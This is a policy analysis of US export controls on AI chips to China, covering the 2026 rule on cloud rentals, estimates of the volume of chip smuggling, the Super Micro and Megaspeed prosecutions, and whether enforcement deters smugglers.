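In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to some cloud services. Industry groups and foreign governments objected to giving the United States such broad power over a service that crosses borders (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its existing powers to restrict some rentals, saying its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote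 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

Since November 19, the rule has required anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips to have a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, so INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be about seven times the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies to the combined total of data centres linked to work as one, and an operator cannot avoid it by waiting until the chips arrive to start serving Chinese customers.

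A Chinese company could still rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be enough to run many copies of a finished model, but training one large model across distant data centres is much harder. The limit is therefore better suited to slowing the training of leading models than to ending Chinese use of American chips.

The knowledge test also leaves part of the old problem unsolved. An exporter that does not know who will rent the chips may not need a licence under this part of the rule, although BIS's red flags about rental companies still apply. Chips sent to a data centre inside the United States are not exports, so the rule does not appear to stop Chinese companies from renting them there. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to settle whether export controls can cover such rentals.

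It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese companies. Data centres that already served them above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't get one may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat, because a cloud company that cannot buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers. The law firm also disputes BIS's suggestion that some earlier rentals were already illegal, so the first effects may include lawsuits as well as cancelled contracts.

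The limit is much stricter than Nvidia's terms, which reportedly let cloud companies sell up to 49 percent of their services to Chinese firms. Under those terms, an operator with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times what the rule allows without a licence.

### Legal supply as leakage

Critics object that a policy cannot stop leakage by making it legal. If all 880,000 approved chips were H200s and reached China, they would provide about three times as much computing power as all the diverted or missing chips in Epoch AI's count. Even if smuggling then stopped, China would have more American computing power than before. To reduce the total, each H200 sold would have to prevent the smuggling of more than one H200's worth of computing power, and there is not enough known smuggling for that. Supporters therefore have to show other benefits, such as revenue,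 better information about who has the chips, or lasting Chinese dependence on American chips.

Dependence is the most important of these and the most doubtful. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* says Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models in one recent year on American hardware. Supporters could take that as proof of dependence, but it also means American chips helped build models that compete with American ones. The dependence may not last, either. According to Just Security, Huawei is investing in ways to make CUDA work with other companies' chips, which would make switching easier.

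Another objection is that China's military could use the chips. Burnham cites a New York Times report that the Chinese armed forces tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips before and after the controls began, for units whose work includes nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. They kept buying Nvidia chips while using more of Huawei's, which suggests that the Chinese alternatives were not yet good enough. Some of their requests were for the H200, which Washington now licenses for sale. The H200 rule forbids military use, but a Chinese buyer may be unable to refuse its government.

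Congress may soon narrow the policy. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links lawmakers' new interest to the scandal that led Huang to resign in November, and the negotiated defence bill would further restrict chip sales to China.

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell chips comparable to those China can already make, but limit the total so that America kept more computing power overall. This would take customers from Huawei without giving China a kind of chip it lacked. But a limit on China's total would have to include rented and smuggled chips as well as licensed ones, and the government has no reliable count of the rented or smuggled chips.

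## How much computing power leaks, through whom, and whether it matters

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public study of the amount of chip smuggling, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5.

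### From allegations to an estimate

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a reseller. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips at both points. To estimate how many left the supply chain, it used indictments and investigative journalism to compile twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

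Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumed that at least half of the servers in the Super Micro case did, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres did too. It subtracted about another 20 percent to allow for inaccurate reports. To account for undetected smuggling, it then divided the result by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found, which it put at 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

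A rough version of this calculation uses the middle of each range. Super Micro contributes 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 56,000 and the other ten cases 30,000, for a total of 192,000. Subtracting 20 percent leaves about 154,000. The table shows how the final figure depends on the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling found | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
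| 25% | 620,000 |
| 33% | 470,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI chose 25 percent partly because studies suggest that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. A smuggler's chance of punishment is probably lower than the detection rate, since some allegations come from journalists and lead to no penalty. A 25 percent detection rate is therefore compatible with the 10 percent chance of a maximum fine that smugglers' prices seemed to imply.

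Epoch AI estimated the Chinese side of the trade by multiplying the number of resellers by the number of chips each one sells. Following Grunewald and Fist, it assumed that there were 38 to 150 resellers in 2024 and that most sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 resellers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. Some users arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI also assumed that only about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through resellers. That would raise the total in this example to about 146,000. For 2025, it widened the range of reseller numbers to between 20 and 200 and allowed for much larger resellers while the H20 was unavailable. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

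The final estimate averages the two methods, with more weight on the diversion cases because indictments give specific quantities. Its median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, since both methods allow a small chance of a very high total and averaging them pushes the median up.

### How the estimates compare

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from the low tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, counts each of those chips as an H100 and adds a new estimate for 2025. Epoch AI counts the same chips as only 103,000 H100-equivalents, because Grunewald and Fist's model implies that about a third were older A100s.

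| Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes smugglers brought in more of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Its annual medians do not add up to its total because medians of uncertain quantities generally don't.

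These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI borrowed their method of counting resellers. One new case can also change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case in March 2026.

Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have reason to hide a shipment's destination from Malaysian officials but not from Chinese ones, because reselling these chips is legal in China. At the prices in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy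 about 190,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's total. However, trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

Epoch AI calculates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply 16 percent, partly because its total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of China's computing power, according to ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents |
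|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| *Total* | *about 2.8 million* |

Without the rented chips, the smuggled share rises to 25 percent. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China needs to train and run its models. It reached almost the same total, although its author considers that method less precise.

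If these medians are right, Chinese companies rent more than twice as much computing power as smugglers have brought in. More smuggling investigators would do little about rentals, most of which were legal until November 2026.

The smuggled chips may also be less useful than their number suggests, because Nvidia does not service them and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can repair them. Epoch AI estimates that they provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) compares 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. They are a small loss for the United States but a large gain for China, which has far fewer chips.

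### A few large schemes or many small ones

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list, or 89 percent. Aperia, a Singaporean company, comes next with about 10,000. Several of the other cases involve fewer than 2,000.

Both of the large figures are uncertain. Prosecutors say $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to a front company, but they trace only $510 million worth to China. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in a 2025 audit, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if Megaspeed smuggled nothing and only half of the Super Micro servers reached China, the Super Micro case would make up 70 percent of the remaining total.

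If the whole trade is this concentrated, BIS could achieve a lot by assigning its few investigators to the largest foreign buyers. The people behind such large schemes would be hard to replace. But the largest buyers are also the easiest for sellers to check. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told the Senate Nvidia had difficulty controlling diversion because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". Yet Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed bought some hardware directly from Nvidia. Concentration is therefore a reason to focus on big buyers, whether investigators or sellers do the checking.

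The 89 percent may also overstate large schemes' share, because they involve more people, leave more records and attract more attention. Suppose that investigators and journalists have found half of the computing power that large schemes smuggled, but only 5 percent of what small ones smuggled. The true totals would then be 504,000 H100-equivalents for large schemes and 600,000 for small ones, so large schemes would account for less than half of the trade. Epoch AI's reason for assuming a fairly high detection rate also applies mainly to large operations, since a student who smuggles six chips once has no earlier shipments to expose.

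Banned chips seem to have a broad retail market inside China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors selling them online, many offering dozens a month, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. More recently, financing documents indicated that the Chinese AI company Moonshot was renting banned servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

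Many small shops can still depend on a few large smugglers. A shop that sells 40 chips may have bought them from a wholesaler that diverted 40,000. One reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of the more than $1 billion in sales that the Financial Times found in mid-2025. Those sales were less concentrated than the diversion cases on Epoch AI's list, but still far from evenly spread across sellers.

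Medium-sized cases have also kept appearing since Epoch AI's count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips, enough to rank fourth on the list.

### Whether Epoch AI counted some chips twice

In December 2026 prosecutors connected the two largest cases. They allege that a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, conspired with two of the people already charged in the Super Micro case to divert servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, US Department of Justice, 2026). Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the front company in the Super Micro case as separate buyers with different suppliers.

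Prosecutors also allege that one defendant had a broker buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). Super Micro says it had blocked Megaspeed from buying its products since February 2025 (The Straits Times, 2026, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*). That block could explain the need for a front company.

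A thousand servers with eight chips each would hold 8,000 chips, equivalent to at most about 20,000 H100s if all were B200s. Epoch AI would have counted them twice only if they were among both the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers and the 50,000 chips Nvidia could not find. Removing 20,000 H100 equivalents from the list would reduce its total by about 7 percent and leave the two cases' share at 89 percent.

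The overlap could be larger, because the alleged scheme may have supplied Megaspeed in other ways. At most, the Super Micro total would include all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The rough estimate at a 25 percent detection rate would then fall from about 620,000 to 435,000, which is still within Epoch AI's range, and Super Micro would account for 82 percent of the shortened list.

If the allegations are true, the two cases were partly the work of one network, which makes the known trade look even more concentrated. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than in all twelve of Epoch AI's cases, although Grunewald notes that the overlap with Megaspeed's purchases is unclear. The Congressional Research Service gives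 the same value for chips that Megaspeed reportedly provided to data centres used by Chinese firms, so some of the chips may have been rented abroad instead of smuggled.

### Three routes into China

C4ADS searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers were companies without credentials, and the chips were hidden inside much larger contracts. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some of the universities that bought Nvidia chips were already on an American blacklist.

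American investigators can do little about a sale between two parties in China, and Nvidia is unlikely to know the seller. Stopping these purchases depends on keeping chips out of China or disabling them there. Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers and could not train a leading model. But most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, and a few servers may be enough for some weapons research. This route could therefore matter more for the military purpose of the controls than its size suggests.

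C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than one server in the $120 million Malaysian order. Under Grunewald and Aarne's proposal, private inspectors would seldom visit such small buyers. Because these shipments appear in trade records, BIS could find more of them with better data analysis, as supporters of enforcement recommend. Sellers have told journalists that some smugglers label their chips as tea or toys, and BIS would still miss those. The November 2026 rule requires licences for five countries but not for Vietnam or India, so extending it to them might help.

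The remaining route depends on hiding who owns a company. C4ADS found that Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, has a web of owners who may have ties to China. A seller or licensing officer who examined those owners before the first large order could have prevented far more leakage than intercepting small parcels could. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List only in November 2026.

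University purchases and the 50 shipments together total about $15 million, or 0.3 percent of Megaspeed's imports. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named and Megaspeed rented out many of its chips in Southeast Asia. It still suggests that ownership checks should start with the largest importers.

### Whether the controls still slow China

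Despite the leaks, the United States has far more computing power than China. About 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The controls may have sped up Chinese chipmakers' development, as Jensen Huang argued in AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025), but Chinese production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind through 2030. Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, so it also relies on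 stockpiled, less suitable and smuggled memory.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the United States' lead in computing power in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if it restricted rentals, stopped smuggling and withdrew the licences for H200 sales. These three sources would therefore provide about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Stopping smuggling alone would have a smaller effect, which Rhodium does not estimate separately.

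By 2030 the size of the American lead depends more on China's own chip production. Under tight controls, Rhodium expects the lead to grow to 17 times if that production increases slowly, but to shrink to 5 times if it increases quickly. Keeping chipmaking equipment and memory from China may then matter as much as catching people who smuggle finished chips.

Some critics reply that hardware limits are futile because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power. DeepSeek's R1 is their usual example, although DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's powerful H800s. More efficient methods also help American companies, which can apply them to more chips.

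A simple model shows what efficiency does to a lead. If an American company has a certain multiple of a Chinese company's computing power, the time the Chinese company needs to match its rival's present ability is

lag in years = log(multiple) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Yearly growth here includes gains from both additional chips and better methods. If each year the Chinese company's computing power doubles and better methods triple each chip's productivity, its effective computing power grows sixfold a year. A sixfold disadvantage therefore puts it 12 months behind.

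| Yearly improvement in methods | Lag with a sixfold disadvantage | Lag with a twelvefold disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 17 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 10 months |

Faster progress in methods shortens the lead that a hardware advantage gives, but does not eliminate it. In this example, doubling the American lead in chips would delay the Chinese company by another three to five months. The model leaves out copying a rival's methods or outputs, which could shorten the lag. It also covers only the development of AI systems. Once two companies have equally good systems, the one with six times as many chips can still run about six times as many copies.

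*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and names chip controls and an American crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. A nine-month lag suggests that leakage has not let China catch up. But it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from chip controls, because the same lag could reflect a sixfold or a twelvefold disadvantage in computing power, depending on how quickly methods improve.

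People also disagree about how much a delay of a few months is worth. Rhodium traces much of this dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. If AI can soon build its own successors without human help, the country that gets there first might gain a lasting lead, and stopping even a modest amount of leakage could be important. Huang and others expect a more gradual process. If they are right, a few months' delay might not be worth the lost sales and the encouragement to Chinese chipmakers.

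## Whether prosecutions deter smuggling

American prosecutors have brought at least four chip-smuggling cases that each involve more than $100 million, and Singapore has brought another. The largest, which concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, shows that investigators can reach far and that a company's own checks can fail for a long time.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send Super Micro's servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

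The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if the company would use them itself. Super Micro shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to the company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly prepared false records so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

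The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, a fifth of the two-year total in about three weeks. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted sales to much of Southeast Asia, was due to take effect on May 15, so the smugglers may have been hurrying to ship the servers before then.

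The buyer still had to convince Super Micro that it had the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones, where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. Some were in a rented warehouse during a Super Micro audit in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Switching on a few of the machines would have exposed the fraud, which an inspector who only counted servers and read the stickers would have missed.

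### Megaspeed and the December charges

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors replaced the March indictment with one that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the Chinese businessman accused of buying servers for Megaspeed and its customers. He allegedly financed the purchases, coordinated shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

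The new charges also allege that Liaw got around his own company's compliance staff, who had put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order through a Japanese company and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June. In July, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly to "catch up the early market share".

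The Straits Times reports that prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. They also have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful, and have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part. But Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations.

So far, only Sun's guilt is settled. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). He pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because Super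 Micro received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang and Shao are fugitives. The roles of Liaw, Shao and Megaspeed therefore remain allegations, as does the amount that reached China.

Reports differ on when the alleged scheme began. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, says around 2024, while China Economic Review, summarising another Reuters report, gives October 2023. In either case, at least two years probably passed before the first charges.

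### What the case shows about each approach

Supporters of enforcement can point out that investigators reached a co-founder of a major server maker. A board member who can allegedly steer billions of dollars of orders past his own compliance department is much harder to replace than a shell company, which a smuggler can replace in days. If all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, the scheme would account for about a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. Ending it could therefore reduce leakage considerably, even if the arrests deterred nobody else.

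But the arrests came late. American authorities say they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the busiest weeks of the alleged scheme came in the spring of 2025. Export controls work best if someone stops the next shipment, but prosecutors want a complete case. Investigators need time to trace owners, obtain messages and persuade a court, and shipments can continue in the meantime. BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List sooner, but that might have warned the people under investigation.

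Supporters of the structural approach can point to Super Micro's part in the affair. If it earned the 10 percent margin assumed earlier for a server maker, it made $250 million on the $2.5 billion of sales. Its staff blocked Megaspeed and audited the other buyer, but a senior sales executive stood to gain from deals that compliance staff were supposed to stop. A company facing a large penalty for diversion would have more reason to test the servers properly and to keep salespeople away from the audits.

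The case is a less convincing example of sellers who avoid punishment by staying ignorant. If a court finds that Liaw knew where the servers were going, BIS could attribute his knowledge to Super Micro. Strict liability would make it easier to impose a penalty, but current law may already be enough in this case.

### Four smaller cases

Operation Gatekeeper was a year-long investigation by BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips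 to China* reports that Hsu paid a supplier in North Carolina $53 million, and that prosecutors estimate only about $50 million worth of chips reached China. Agents seized more than $50 million worth during the wider operation.

Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation. Workers for one of them, Fanyue Gong, allegedly removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses and relabelled the chips with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The other, Benlin Yuan, ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese technology company. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips and discussed what story might persuade the authorities to release a detained shipment.

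In another case, sellers could stop the order before anything shipped. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy restricted chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The order was reportedly worth about $170 million and collapsed after Nvidia staff in Thailand asked the supposed buyer about it. The check would have cost almost nothing, and it kept the chips from leaving, which years of investigation usually cannot do.

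The Earthmade case took much longer. Greg Lui, the company's owner, allegedly shipped more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024, but a grand jury did not indict him until September 29, 2026. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers, worth $7.6 million, that Lui allegedly sent to Kuala Lumpur. According to prosecutors, an accomplice later told an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had them. Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in less than ten months, which was an obvious reason to ask who wanted the servers.

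Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that police in the country's $390 million fraud case had acted on an anonymous tip, and that the suppliers were Dell and Super Micro. A fraud charge treats those suppliers as the victims, so it gives them no new reason to check their customers.

| Case | Value | Time from first alleged offence to charges | Who raised the alarm | Outcome for the accused | Action against the supplier |
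|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | 2 to 2½ years | Unclear | One guilty plea, one man awaiting trial, two fugitives | Super Micro not charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million, of which about $50 million reached China | About a year | Unclear | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; he faced up to 10 years | None announced |
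| Thailand order | About $170 million | Nothing shipped | Nvidia staff, reportedly | Three people charged | None announced |
| Earthmade | Over $300 million | About 3 years | Unclear | Owner arrested; up to 20 years on each conspiracy count | Reseller's owner charged, but not the manufacturer |
| Singapore | $390 million | 1 to 2 years | Anonymous tip | Three people charged with fraud | Treated as victims |

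The two known warnings of smuggling came from a seller's staff and an informant. Two is too small a sample to prove that investigators rarely find smuggling by themselves, but it supports the proposals to reward informants and make sellers question their buyers. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, found shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025. A seller might have spotted either before the goods left.

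### Certainty, severity and delay

In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the American criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught discourages crime much more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences adds little deterrence. Under Becker's condition, certainty and severity are interchangeable, because doubling either the chance or the size of a penalty doubles the expected loss. In practice, people seem to give much less weight to a distant punishment than to an immediate one.

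Suppose a smuggler cares 20 percent less about each year than about the year before it. For each prison sentence, the table shows how many years would seem equally bad to the smuggler if every year mattered as much as one served now.

| Sentence | If prison begins at once | If prison begins three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 years | 4.9 | 2.5 |

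Suppose a smuggler gives each future year 20 percent less weight than the year before it. Doubling a sentence from 10 to 20 years then makes it only about a tenth worse to him. A three-year delay roughly halves the weight of any sentence, so 20 years in prison after a three-year investigation seems hardly worse to him than three years right away. The 20 percent rate is only an assumption, and Nagin found that researchers had studied the speed of punishment much less than its certainty. But the example suggests that Congress would gain little by raising the maximum prison terms for smuggling.

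Sentences may also be far below the maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Other defendants may get much longer terms, particularly if a jury convicts them in a billion-dollar case.

Nagin's review also distinguishes two ways in which police deter crime. Officers can make an offence look too risky by standing where it might happen, or they can catch offenders afterwards. The evidence for the first is much stronger. An inspector who might turn up at a data centre next week is more like the officer on the street than a prosecutor who brings charges after three years is, so BIS might deter more smuggling by assigning new agents to unannounced visits than to old cases.

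Most of this research is about ordinary crimes such as burglary and drunk driving. Chip smugglers plan for months and handle large sums, so they may weigh penalties more carefully. An executive such as Liaw also has a career and a reputation to lose. So the findings are better evidence of which part of a punishment matters most than of how many smugglers a prosecution will deter.

The risk also depends on where a smuggler lives. Prosecutors charged 11 people in the four American cases. The two known fugitives are Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, and Shao, a citizen of China. The Associated Press reported that investigators think Shao is in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. A photograph in the indictment shows Shao and Liaw visiting an American manufacturer's office in California in about January 2025. Shao can no longer make such a trip safely, but he can still send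 messages and money. Prosecutions therefore probably discourage brokers in Texas or California much more than buyers in Shenzhen, who may respond by recruiting people outside America's reach.

### Who takes over after an arrest

Research on illegal drugs gives some idea of how quickly traffickers replace one another. The number of people in American prisons for drug offences rose about fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000. In a 2004 study, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated that tougher punishment since 1985 had made cocaine only 5 to 15 percent more expensive. New sellers had taken over most of the trade, apparently without demanding much more for the risk.

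If prosecutions had a similar effect on chips, a smuggled chip that now costs $32,500 would cost at most about $37,400. Many companies would still pay that for a chip they could not buy legally.

Arrests may work better when they remove a supplier that many traffickers depend on. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) studied the American government's 1995 shutdown of two firms that supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine nationally. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent, and hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months.

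Chip smugglers have fewer alternatives than drug makers because they need products designed by one company. A corrupt executive at a server maker is more like a company that supplies chemicals to drug makers than a street dealer. Still, smugglers could turn to another server maker, a distributor or a data centre that resells its own machines. The methamphetamine case suggests that the disruption from a large arrest may not last, so prosecutors should use the months afterwards to close those routes too.

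Megaspeed's alleged response to losing its supplier shows how smugglers can replace a blocked buyer without anyone new joining the trade. After Super Micro's compliance hold in February 2025, Megaspeed could no longer order servers under its own name, so the same key people allegedly kept working together and used another name in Japan. Blocking one buyer is therefore unlikely to achieve much unless someone also examines companies that suddenly place similar orders.

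### Prices, supply and routes after a crackdown

If prosecutions deter smugglers, smuggled chips should become harder to find or more expensive. Singapore's arrests in February 2025 provide an early test. Hsu's network kept exporting until May. The busiest weeks of the alleged Super Micro scheme began about two months after the arrests. The $1 billion of banned chips that the Financial Times traced reached China after the arrests. The arrests did not stop the trade, although it might have grown even faster without them.

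Prices in 2025 also give little sign that smugglers feared prosecution. The Financial Times reported that a rack of eight B200s cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May, but 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $489,000) by July. That was still about 50 percent more than similar products cost in the United States, compared with the 30 percent median markup that Grunewald and Fist had found. The higher markup might reflect greater risk, but it might also reflect the novelty of the B200, and the fall in price since May suggests that the racks were becoming easier to get.

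These months are a weak test of whether American prosecutions deter smuggling, because the largest prosecutions had not begun. Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, and prosecutors did not charge Liaw until March 2026. A smuggler deciding whether to place an order in the spring of 2025 had seen few people go to prison for smuggling AI chips, and so had little reason to be deterred.

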